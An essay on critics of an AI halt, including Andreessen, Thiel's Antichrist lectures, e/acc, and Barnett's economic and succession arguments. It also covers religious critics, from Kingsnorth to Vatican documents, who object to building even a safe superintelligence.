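Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made his case in two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, he wrote that every important technology from electric lighting to the internet had set off a moral panic, and that fear of AI was the latest. He admitted that some technologies had done real harm and that a panic can start from a reasonable concern, but he argued that panic inflates the concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly. He also thought that AI could not decide to kill anyone, because it is code that people write and own, and it does not want anything.

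In October Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), likened to a creed, counting 113 uses of "we believe". Andreessen argued that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is a form of murder. By this reasoning, if AI would have found a cure next year and a regulator delays it by five years, the patients who die in the meantime are the regulator's victims, even though nobody can name them.

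Yudkowsky reasoned the same way about the FDA's delays. An accelerationist can fairly ask why he counts the invisible victims of slow drug approval but wants to halt a technology that might cure far more people. He answers that he does count them, but expects superintelligence to kill those same patients along with everyone else. Andreessen's charge of murder assumes that AI will be safe, and if it isn't, the charge applies better to the people building it.

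The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", beginning with Based Beff Jezos. This is the online persona of Guillaume Verdon, a former Google physicist who helped to found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name parodies effective altruism. In notes posted under pseudonyms in 2022, he and a co-author argued from thermodynamics that the universe tends to produce structures that capture and use more and more energy, including life and civilisation, and that people should help this process along. They also said they had no particular allegiance to biological intelligence.

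This is a poor basis for accusing anyone of betrayal. Even if the physics is right, a tendency in nature isn't desirable just because it is natural. Tumours, for example, are also good at capturing energy. The transhumanists of the 1990s wanted longer and better lives for people. Someone who doesn't mind whether people or machines inherit the future has moved further from that aim than Yudkowsky has.

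Andreessen's argument from past panics is more serious. People who make an exception for AI mostly accept the historical record and deny only that it applies to superintelligence. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), written by someone who marched for a pause that spring, predicts that AI will be good for the human race, "aside from the bit where I expect AI to kill us all". Elmore takes the same view in her argument about bucket errors.

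The record of panics also leaves out the alarms that were justified. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton warned that putting lead in petrol would poison the public. Manufacturers dismissed her fears, and governments took half a century to start phasing out the lead. A list of foolish predictions about trains and telephones shows that people often fear the wrong things, but estimating how often warnings are right would require a list of all of them, including those from people who understood the technology well and did not oppose technology in general.

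*But AI is different*, published in May 2026, makes a subtler version of the argument. It describes Russian intellectuals who debated their country's economic future in terms of "the working class" against "the people", or universal laws against Russia's uniqueness. None of them considered what now seems to have mattered far more, such as voluntary exchange and knowledge scattered among millions of people. The author wonders whether today's arguments about misalignment and explosive growth are equally irrelevant. They may be, which is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but Andreessen's confidence also depends on a theory about machines that nobody has built, so we still have no reason to feel safe.

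### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has a more personal connection with the people he accuses. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, citing a book on OpenAI, reports that Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005 and that the next year the two of them and Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford University.

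In September 2025 Thiel began a series of four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, rises to power shortly before the end of the world. Journalists soon obtained recordings. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He said that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg were "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for a world government to stop science.

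Thiel starts from what he calls a plot hole in two old novels about the Antichrist, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson. Neither properly explains how one man comes to rule the whole world. In Thiel's explanation, the Antichrist talks constantly about Armageddon and promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, and frightened people give a world government enough power to prevent the catastrophe. That government can suppress any science it considers dangerous, and no country remains outside it to resist or offer refuge. Arc reports that Thiel regards "one world or not" and "antichrist or Armageddon" as the same question.

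Thiel can support the charge with a real text, Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II Apocalypse Now*, the interviewer compared the paper with a 1946 film that told viewers to choose between world government and nuclear destruction, and Thiel agreed that the message was the same. The paper compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most are white or grey, but a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. If the urn contains black balls, Bostrom argued, avoiding disaster might take policing thorough enough to stop any individual and global governance strong enough to stop any state. He presented this as an analysis of what safety would require and discussed the dangers of such measures, but he still gave reasons for concentrating power on a scale that no government has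 ever achieved.

The argument also works without the theology. Past tyrannies were defeated in war, fell behind freer neighbours or lost citizens to emigration, but a global tyranny would have no neighbours to defeat it, outpace it or take in its citizens. If it also controlled research, nobody could invent a way to overthrow it. Under Bostrom's own definition, that could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher quoted in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, argues that the global government needed to enforce a ban on AI would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny". On this view, people who seek a ban because they worry about existential risk would be creating such a risk themselves.

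Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* quotes a short statement by Yudkowsky in reply to Thiel. Yudkowsky said he understood that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider it compatible with conventional belief to identify the Antichrist with proposals to regulate the AI industry. This answers Thiel's theology but not his political argument. Yudkowsky could also have noted that in Paul's letter, people say "peace and safety" just before sudden destruction comes upon them. That describes someone who calls a dangerous technology harmless at least as well as it describes Yudkowsky, who has promised nobody peace or safety.

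Thiel also misdescribes Yudkowsky and Bostrom, neither of whom wants to stop all science. His estimate of AI explains much of the disagreement. In a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he guessed that its effect would be roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s. Accepting a world government for protection from something like that would be absurd, and Yudkowsky would presumably agree. But Thiel's estimate doesn't settle what to do if AI could kill everyone.

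Several journalists have pointed out how well the theory suits Thiel's investments. Gizmodo called his visions of the apocalypse self-serving, and *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described his Antichrist as a composite of everyone who would constrain his portfolio. Palantir sells governments surveillance software that a world state would certainly want, and Douthat has suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find it useful. But the theory could be convenient for Thiel and still be true, and he was arguing against regulators long before he mentioned the Antichrist.

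### The 2026 version

*Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Thiel was connecting his warnings to the "end of modernity", with Thunberg as a leading example. He took the lectures to Rome in March. The National Catholic Reporter noted that Catholic universities initially associated with the event later denied any official involvement. Fortune (2026) described a hostile article that accused him of wanting to replace democracy with a "superplutocracy", an elite that would watch over humanity and guard it from the Antichrist. If that reading is fair, his solution has the same fault as the danger he warns about.

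On 13 July Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things. It was their second essay for the magazine, after "Voyages to the End of the World", which First Things' *Where Is the Antichrist?* dates to November 2025. They claim that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and mostly kept quiet about it. They think Benedict saw the spirit of the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. Solovyov's Antichrist also promises peace, and he holds an honorary degree from Tübingen, where Küng taught.

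Lichtenberg reported in July that the essay's Antichrist was a regulator of technology and climate. That describes the lectures better than the essay, which never mentions Yudkowsky, Bostrom or a treaty. AI appears once, in a list of existential dangers that young people "understand and fear", alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and demographic collapse. Thiel has widened his charge to include peace projects in general, but the essay contains less criticism of AI safety than the lectures did. Its argument is also weaker, because in the lectures he at least explained how fear of a machine could lead to a world state, whereas Küng's common ethic had no inspectors and no army.

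### What powers a treaty would need

Whether a halt would lead to world government depends on what enforcing it would require. MIRI's proposed treaty would rely on inspections, limits on published research and, as a last resort, force. The treaty body would have a great deal of power over one industry but far less power than a government, since it would not need to collect taxes, run criminal courts or command its own army.

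Arms control suggests that such powers need not spread. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material in most of the world's countries. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited private chemical factories since 1997. Neither inspectorate has turned into a government, and both still depend on member states for money and enforcement. If anything, they are usually too weak. North Korea, for example, expelled the nuclear inspectors and tested a bomb in 2006. The 1946 film was wrong that the world had to choose between a single government and nuclear war, because it got neither.

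Thiel has better precedents in finance. He told his audience that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money", and blamed tax treaties, sanctions, and the surveillance of payments that expanded under the US Patriot Act of 2001. Governments introduced some of these powers to catch terrorists and found many other uses for them, because nearly everything people do involves money. More and more of what people do also involves AI. An inspector who could read what every large computer was doing would learn a lot about the companies and citizens using it, and governments would be tempted to keep looking after the emergency had passed. A careful treaty would let inspectors count chips and measure how much computing the chips do, without letting them read the content.

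Powerful states could also abuse a treaty even if there were no world government. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they believed it was hiding forbidden weapons, but it had none. A government could bomb a data centre on equally bad evidence.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails because arms control can tolerate some failures. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and none of those failures was fatal. If Yudkowsky is right, a single failure of a ban on superintelligence would be fatal, so the ban would have to be stricter than any arms treaty so far.

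A halt would also become harder to enforce every year. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number each year. After ten years it would need about 100 chips, and after fifteen only three. Inspectors would start by watching a few hundred enormous buildings and end up having to watch offices and garages. MIRI wants to slow this process by banning some research, but that means policing what scientists tell one another. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which wants to automate all human work, has written that an indefinite pause would probably require a "worldwide police state". This is an exaggeration for the first few years, but it becomes more plausible the longer the halt lasts.

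Barnett has also argued, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, that a temporary halt may become permanent without anyone intending it. He pointed to nuclear power in the United States, where building a plant is legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990 because regulators could keep adding requirements. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany declared a short moratorium and later closed all its reactors. People with other motives, such as fear for their jobs, could likewise take over an AI pause.

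His example is good evidence that restrictions can outlive their purpose, but it is evidence against the claim that they lead to a police state, because American regulators stalled the nuclear industry for decades and the country remained a democracy. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar point about prosperity, since growth and innovation continued in other industries. However, nuclear power was easy to hold back because customers could buy electricity from coal and gas plants instead, whereas a company that gave up superintelligence would have nothing comparable to sell.

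The worry about world government is therefore a weak objection to a halt of a few years, when inspectors could watch a small number of huge data centres, but a strong one to a halt that continues for decades while the necessary hardware shrinks. Because MIRI's proposal is open-ended, its supporters are more exposed to Thiel's argument than they need to be.

### If AI comes to drive most growth

Barnett makes a different charge in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, which was online by March 2026. People who want a pause often say they favour technology and growth, with AI as the single exception. He thinks this claim will become harder to believe as AI accounts for a larger share of growth. Simple economic models suggest that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. Nearly all progress would then come from AI, and stopping it would be much like stopping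 technology altogether.

He compares a pause in AI today to a pause in electricity in 1880. Electricity was then one technology among many and contributed almost nothing to growth. A pause would have done little harm in 1881, but by 1920 it would have held up progress in factories, transport, communications and medicine.

To see how the cost rises, suppose that everything except AI raises income by 2% a year and that a halt removes AI's entire contribution. The last column shows how much lower income would be after a ten-year halt than without one.

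| Growth added by AI (percentage points a year) | Total growth | AI's share of growth | Income lost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 50% | 18% |
| 8 | 10% | 80% | 53% |
| 18 | 20% | 90% | 80% |

In the first row, the exception would set people back by about one year's ordinary growth. In the last row, which matches the tenfold increase Barnett has in mind, people would be a fifth as rich as they could have been.

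Nobody knows how soon the lower rows might apply. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records a debate between Barnett and his colleague Ege Erdil about when growth in the United States would exceed 5% a year. Barnett's median estimate was between 2035 and 2040, and Erdil's was between 2055 and 2060. Current growth figures are also easy to misread. Yglesias expects people to notice that building data centres accounts for much of recent American growth, subtract it, and conclude that the economy would otherwise be doing badly. He objects that in a dynamic market economy, many of those builders and investors would presumably have found something else to do without AI.

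One reader of Barnett's post questioned whether a halt would remove all of AI's contribution to growth. The reader thought that if AI's intelligence stayed at its 2027 level, growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year, because companies would keep adapting existing systems to new uses such as robots. Even with a pause by 2027, the reader expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030.

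If growth during a halt were 5%, the loss in the third row would fall from 53% to 37%, and in the last from 80% to 74%. Those losses are still large, but they are relative to an extraordinary boom. Even with the halt, income would grow by 63% over the decade, compared with 22% at the old rate of 2%, so people living through it would be unlikely to think technology had been halted.

Barnett replied that most supporters of a pause want to limit the supply of advanced chips, which robot developers also need. He granted that robotics depends more on data than on computing, but said that one of the main ways to get the data is to simulate robots on computers. More expensive chips would therefore slow progress in robotics, though less than in language models. He was also confident that robots would not take over 10% of current manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause. If limits on chips cut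 growth during the pause from 5% to 3.5%, the loss in the third row would go back up to 46%.

The extent of this damage depends on the kind of halt. A cap on the largest training runs would leave companies free to use their existing chips for robots or for serving customers. A ban on new data centres is cruder, because companies run existing models in the same buildings where they train new ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for such a moratorium in 2026. Leicht warned in *Press Play To Continue* that it would crash the AI market and pause the progress that AI is driving. Barnett's criticism looks right, at least for that bill.

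Barnett doubts that allowing narrow AI would preserve most of the growth, as holders of the exception might hope. In a comment under his essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he predicted that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also required other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. Better medical AI would likewise discover treatments faster than the rest of the economy could make and deliver them. He concluded that what makes general agents useful also makes them risky, so removing the danger would make them less useful.

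That last claim creates a problem for Barnett's argument about growth. If AI's usefulness and danger have the same source, the danger rises with AI's share of growth, so a larger share doesn't settle whether to go ahead. Someone who refuses the only food in the house because they think it is poisoned is not opposed to eating, though refusing does them more harm the hungrier they get. Barnett is right that the exception may come to cover most of technology, and that its supporters should then stop calling it small, but he has not shown that it would be inconsistent with technological optimism.

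### Worlds that have already ended

In his post, Barnett also denies that AI is the first technology to threaten the world. He writes that for hunter-gatherers, the tribe was the world, and that agriculture wiped out many of their cultures by leading to wars, slavery and the replacement of whole populations. Humanity survived, and he is glad that it took up farming. He thinks that equating the end of humanity with the end of the world may one day seem as narrow as equating the end of a tribe with it, because AIs will be a new class of sapient beings with lives of their own. He believes that most future relationships, discoveries and joys will belong to digital people.

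He does not hope for human extinction. He predicts that humans and AIs will live together peacefully, and says it would be a terrible tragedy if they did not. In his January essay he calls the alternative a "catastrophe of replacement", a disaster for the eight billion people alive but one that would leave a civilisation of AIs to carry on.

Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to the successionists applies here too, because Barnett assumes that the AIs would be conscious and would live in ways worth caring about. The farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers were human beings who loved their children, made music and grieved for their dead, and many people alive today descend from both groups. Nobody has comparable reason to be confident about what an AI that had killed everyone would value.

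He also describes agriculture as a trade that our ancestors made. The people who took up farming expected their own children to benefit. Many of the hunter-gatherers who lost their land and lives made no such choice, and would not have agreed to die so that strangers could later flourish. Barnett's main reason for speeding up AI is that it would help people who are alive now. By that standard, the happiness of digital successors cannot compensate the people they replace.

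His history gives more support to the other side. When a group with better technology arrived, the people already living there often lost everything, even when the newcomers bore them no particular malice and just wanted the land. Yudkowsky says much the same about superintelligence.

### What changed during 2026

Barnett is still among the firmest opponents of a pause, though he is less absolute than the word "accelerationist" suggests. In his January essay, he accepts that some delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction enough. He thinks that risk is very low and that waiting would do little to lower it. He and his Mechanize co-founders have also criticised the evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett has said that he supports leaving AI development unregulated only for now, because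 existing systems are about as risky as smartphones. Once AI agents are much better, he would make their developers liable for harm and give the AIs rights to own property, make contracts and sue. He already worries that those measures might constrain AI too much.

Others have kept up the harsher tone. Clarke writes in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Theory Is Misguided* that Verdon picked up a remark of Thiel's and called Yudkowsky "basically the Anti-Christ". Semafor reported that when Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 that the United States and China agree on a temporary pause, accelerationists again dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. But Kokotajlo's plan does not depend on that idea, and it includes enough AI progress to produce unprecedented growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. If his group can get both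 the pause and the growth, Barnett's charge that the exception amounts to halting progress would not apply to its plan, though the charge would still apply to a halt as long as the one MIRI wants.

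## Religious critics who see even a safe superintelligence as hubris

Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer who converted to Orthodox Christianity, looks for the Antichrist in AI itself, whereas Peter Thiel looks for him among people who want to stop it. Sayers (2025), in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, interviewed Kingsnorth about his book *Against the Machine* the week it came out in September 2025. Like several other religious critics, Kingsnorth worries more about what people are trying to achieve by building superintelligence than about what might go wrong with it.

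The argument runs as follows:

1. Some aims are wrong for human beings to pursue, whatever comes of them.
2. Building a superintelligence is such an aim, or serves one.
3. People should therefore not build one, even if it would do exactly what they wanted.

Solving alignment does not weaken this argument, because an aligned machine would help people get what they want even if what they want is wrong.

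The tower of Babel illustrates this objection well. In Genesis, God stops the work because the builders are succeeding and, if they continue, nothing they plan will be impossible for them. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister quoted in Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, thinks people have used technology ever since to seek fame and fortune and "to find security outside God".

Few people would reject the first premise outright. Most would think it wrong, for example, to breed a race of contented slaves, however well the breeding worked. The second premise needs more defence. Some critics think people will make superintelligence an idol. Others think building it is a refusal to live within human limits, and others think its builders want a salvation only God can give.

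### A god made by hand

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI that Pope Francis approved, says in paragraph 105 that "the presumption of substituting God for an artifact of human making is idolatry." It suggests that AI might tempt people more than older idols did, because the idols in Psalm 115 have mouths but cannot speak, whereas AI at least seems to speak. It adds that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, and would become slaves to their own work.

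The Patheos blogger religionprof (2026) wrote in *Religion And Rogue AI* that his big concern is that people will treat the work of their own hands as divine, not that AI will become sentient and rebel. Elrod (2025), who teaches AI ethics in the Netherlands, wrote an article in *Christianity Today* comparing advanced AI to the golden calf that the Israelites made in the desert. He argued that no AI system can give people the certainty they crave, and accused some enthusiasts for general AI of open idolatry.

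But other Protestants have shown why this charge does not rule out building the machine. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, discusses Isaiah's mockery of a man who burns half a log to roast his meat and carves the other half into a god. Only his use of the wood differs. In *AI-dolatry*, the Reformed pastor who blogs as dougwils makes a similar point about money. Paul called greed idolatry, yet Christians still have to handle money, so they must demote that idol to its proper place rather than destroy it. On this view, someone could build a superintelligence and use it to cure cancer without ever worshipping it.

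The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* warns that people risk creating a substitute for God when they turn to AI as an "Other" greater than themselves, with which to share "existence and responsibilities". That could happen without formal worship. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) comes close to this, because people would depend on a greater mind that was also an idealised version of themselves. Yudkowsky asked nobody to worship it, but it would be hard to regard a machine as only a tool if it understood every problem better than any person and had the power to act.

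### Living as creatures

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter of church teaching, is largely about AI. In the third chapter, Leo first treats AI as "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" and discusses responsibility, transparency and governance. He discusses transhumanism and posthumanism separately, under the heading "What must not be lost", and calls them "underlying narratives". He therefore accepts the tool but objects to a story that some of its makers tell about it. A response to the encyclical from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, quotes his call for "adequate regulatory tools capable of upholding justice", which implies that he considers some uses of AI acceptable.

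Leo sets the limits, the heart and the grandeur of the human person against the two narratives. He still wants people to become more than they are. His next heading refers to "the authentic 'more than human'", which he associates with grace, or God's unearned help. Transhumanists also want people to become more than they are, but expect to do it themselves. Another heading, "Two cities and two loves", recalls Augustine, who wrote that love of self to the point of contempt for God made the earthly city, and love of God to the point of contempt for self made the heavenly one. Augustine distinguished the cities by what their citizens loved, and by the same standard the reliability of an AI would not settle whether people were right to build it.

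*Antiqua et Nova* makes a more specific criticism in a footnote to paragraph 9, where it accuses transhumanists of treating the body "more as an obstacle than as an integral part" of the person. This fairly describes people who want to leave the body behind by copying their minds into computers. It is less fair to Yudkowsky's case for longer life, since someone who wants a body to keep working at 120 is unlikely to despise it.

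The Anglican's *Before we rewrite theology for AI* gives a Christian reason to value human frailty: God entered "our fragile, conscious, embodied life" and called it worth redeeming. Someone who believes this cannot see frailty as just a defect that engineers have yet to repair. The belief doesn't imply that people should leave every frailty alone, and hardly any Christians think they should.

### Salvation by technique

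In *The Future and the Artificial*, Chaudhary (2024), a Muslim scholar at Cambridge, finds a precedent for AI in the Qur'an's account of Pharaoh. In his telling, Pharaoh organised society around his "immortality project" and finally claimed to be God. Pharaoh's sorcerers convinced people of his power by making ropes and staffs look like living snakes. Chaudhary compares AI engineers to these sorcerers because the engineers also make lifeless things seem alive, and in Islamic teaching life belongs to God.

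He also uses the golden calf, but focuses on what it was made of. The people melted down their own jewellery and heirlooms to cast it, much as AI companies turn humanity's writing and art into language models. In his view, AI has become central to a programme that restates, in purely scientific terms, religious promises about where humanity came from and where it is going.

Kingsnorth makes the widest version of this charge, against what he calls "the Machine". Amelink's *Paul Kingsnorth* describes it as a toxic mix of technology, capitalism and cultural uprooting. According to The Worthy House's *Against the Machine (Kingsnorth)* (2025), the obsession with economic growth drives the Machine, which is now bidding for a throne that has stood empty since the modern West lost its roots. Muehlenberg, a sympathetic reviewer, says in *The Machine, AI, and Transhumanism* (2026) that the new technologies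 are as much about replacing God as Marxism was. Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge* reports that Kingsnorth identifies the Machine first with progress, then with the rise of technology, and finally with the Antichrist.

Kingsnorth isn't making an exception for AI, because he sees the kind of growth that Yudkowsky and Soares applaud, such as London burning coal to industrialise, as the source of the trouble. Cheaney, in *The unmaking of humanity*, mentions a passage in which Kingsnorth quotes Yudkowsky's warning about a superintelligence that gives itself a body made from DNA, after which "we are all going to die". But Kingsnorth's case doesn't depend on Yudkowsky being right about that.

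Cheaney, a Protestant, objects that Kingsnorth leaves God too passive. She writes that an immaterial superintelligence has already become an organic being, in the person of Christ. She thinks that Christians should resist the Machine, but that they do not fight it alone.

### Whether they mean a safe superintelligence

Kingsnorth's objection clearly applies to a superintelligence that works as intended. Most of the other critics discuss AI in general or assume that a superintelligence would be out of control, so it is harder to tell whether their objections apply to a safe one.

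*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, mentions superintelligence as something that some people think possible. Paragraph 101 says the existential risk some AI researchers describe "demands serious attention", and the next paragraph ranks that risk below deliberate misuse. But paragraph 12 denies that AI can think, and a footnote adds that even a general AI that seemed truly intelligent would only be performing functions. If this is right, nobody can commit the hubris of making a mind greater than ours in the full sense, and people could only deceive themselves into thinking they had.

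Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that an algorithm lacks the "divine spark" of human intelligence. A reader replied that even if humans have souls and AIs do not, nobody knows exactly what souls do. Relying on the distinction is dangerous because people might wrongly assume that AI could never become creative enough to threaten them. Benanti himself does not draw that conclusion, and he wants strict limits on superintelligence.

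Leo's more recent remarks are about control. In a post on X at the end of October 2026, he wrote that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He did not say what he would think of a system that was both reliable and exceptionally powerful, the kind the founders of AI safety hope for.

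The British Christians whom Evangelicals Now consulted in September 2026 said even less about a safe superintelligence. Two of them mentioned Babel, but John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought the prospect of extinction "overblown", and the biophysicist David Watts called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth based on a materialist worldview. All of them thought simply rejecting AI was the wrong answer. Religious people who talk of hubris in AI are often urging care, and would not necessarily forbid a safe superintelligence.

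### Medicine, revelation and the calling to create

Medicine is the most obvious difficulty for anyone who defends natural limits. Half of all children once died before growing up, and few churches objected when doctors overcame that limit. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* calls science and technology part of humanity's "collaboration" with God in perfecting creation, so the Vatican needs some way to distinguish medicine from hubris.

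Religious critics can't easily separate medicine from transhumanism by saying that medicine only restores health. A vaccine gives people an immunity that no healthy body has naturally, and Yudkowsky argued in *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* that whatever makes it good to prevent a loss of intelligence also makes it good to add some. The critics have a better answer if the limit concerns dependence on God rather than a particular age or ability, since someone who lives to 150 is still a creature and can still be grateful for it. That answer is compatible with accepting medicine, but it is only an objection to an attitude. It would apply to a proud surgeon but not to a humble AI researcher, so it cannot show that building superintelligence is always wrong.

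A second difficulty is that an argument from Genesis or the Qur'an gives unbelievers no reason to agree, and a government that banned a technology because God forbids it would be imposing a religion on them. Critics can reply that some of their concerns, such as human dignity, do not depend on revelation, and that some secular thinkers also reject the transhumanist aim. They can also ask for a say without asking anyone to share their beliefs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, estimates in *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* that 84% of people follow a traditional religion. Any honest attempt to get the world's consent would have to count these people's objections, whatever their source.

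Chaudhary makes an even narrower request, that individuals and communities remain able to refuse AI without suffering for it. A liberal who thinks Chaudhary's theology is mistaken could grant this for chatbots and household devices. The right to refuse would mean much less with a superintelligence, because people who didn't use it would still live in a world it had remade.

Some believers deny that their faith forbids building superintelligence. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, argues that his religion requires transhumanism. Latter-day Saints believe that people are God's children and can become like God. Cannon sees learning to create as part of that growth, provided that people also become more compassionate. In an older story from the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who returns him to dust when he cannot answer a question.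 That test would be little help today because AI systems can answer questions, but the story does not condemn Rava for trying to create a man.

In *Playing God*, Redding argues that classical Christianity rejects the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that a mind of any intelligence could pursue any goal, because it holds that true intelligence tends towards goodness. He would therefore align AI by bringing it into relationships of reason and trust rather than programming it with fixed values. Yudkowsky made a similar assumption in 1997 and later decided that it could have killed everyone. The devil is also an awkward counterexample from within Christian tradition, since theologians usually describe him as far cleverer than any human and thoroughly evil.

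The Catholic ethicist Brian Patrick Green is more cautious. In the Future of Life Institute's *A Catholic Vision for Positive Futures with AI*, he asks how people might make an AI that shows love of God and neighbour, so he does not consider the project forbidden. Yet he told Christian (2026), in *Experts*, that people should respect the judgment of the AI company leaders who were calling for a slowdown, since they know best what the technology can do. His position is close to that of the technological optimists who make an exception for AI, although he starts from the Gospels.

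### The founders' own hopes

Religious critics have a strong reply to people who call the exception for AI plain engineering. The founders of AI safety hoped to end death, and some of them hoped for a benevolent guardian with almost unlimited power. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) describes parts of Silicon Valley as treating AI as a vision of salvation and extinction. Yudkowsky's *Beyond the Reach of God* supports the comparison, since he had stopped believing in a guardian and hoped that people would one day build one.

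Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* says that comparing ideas about AI with old apocalyptic ideas is now trite, and that many cultures have had apocalyptic ideas. The essay applies the comparison mainly to people who believe that intelligence is destined to shed humanity, and contrasts them with AI safety advocates, who want to prevent that. This difference is important because Yudkowsky is asking governments to stop it, not announcing that it must happen, as a prophet would.

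A hope can resemble religion without being false or wicked. People sought cures at shrines before they had hospitals, and that does not discredit antibiotics. A transhumanist can say that everyone has always wanted to escape death, and that religions promised an escape when nothing else could. But the religious critics are right about a narrower point. Engineering can show whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend, but it cannot show that humanity should want a guardian or that people would live well under one. Yudkowsky and Soares have to defend those hopes separately, because the example of Fermi's reactor does not support them.

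In the response from The Hastings Center, the author argues that something would not become good because an AI chose it, and that people should pursue the good whether or not AI is God. CEV's defenders could agree, since under CEV the AI is supposed to find out what people would value and has no authority of its own.

### Signing the same statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Benanti signed, along with the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

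Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, collects some of their reasons, which differ considerably. Bengio wants to know how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Russell describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Moore calls creating superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Kim objects to racing ahead without "clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests that he might accept a slower project that had them.

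The statement's wording is well suited to technological optimists who make an exception for AI. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, written from the AI safety side, interprets it to mean that nobody should build superintelligence "under anything like present conditions". A transhumanist who hopes conditions will improve can sign it alongside a religious believer who hopes the ban never ends.

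This alliance took some organising. Moore and another evangelical pastor, Samuel Rodriguez, had already written to President Trump in May 2025. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that they favoured powerful AI tools that cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". That September, Benanti led a working group at the Vatican with Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The group appealed to Leo for a prohibition on superintelligence. Tegmark had spoken at the Vatican a year earlier about the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god" to which people could lose control. He borrowed the critics' language of hubris, but his objection about losing control would no longer apply if people could keep it.

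The day after the institute's call, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a similar statement in Rome. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Kim, Moore, Rabbi David Bashevkin and Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute among the signatories. They affirmed that people can "co-create with the Divine", refused to worship AI whatever it achieved, and opposed superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted. They added that AI can truly serve humanity "only by remaining a tool".

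### If alignment were solved

That last condition would divide the allies. Suppose that in 2060 researchers agree that they have solved alignment and large majorities worldwide vote to go ahead, which would meet both conditions in the institute's statement. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably want to build a superintelligence, since they think it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never did. Kingsnorth would still oppose building one, and would probably consider the vote the worst development so far.

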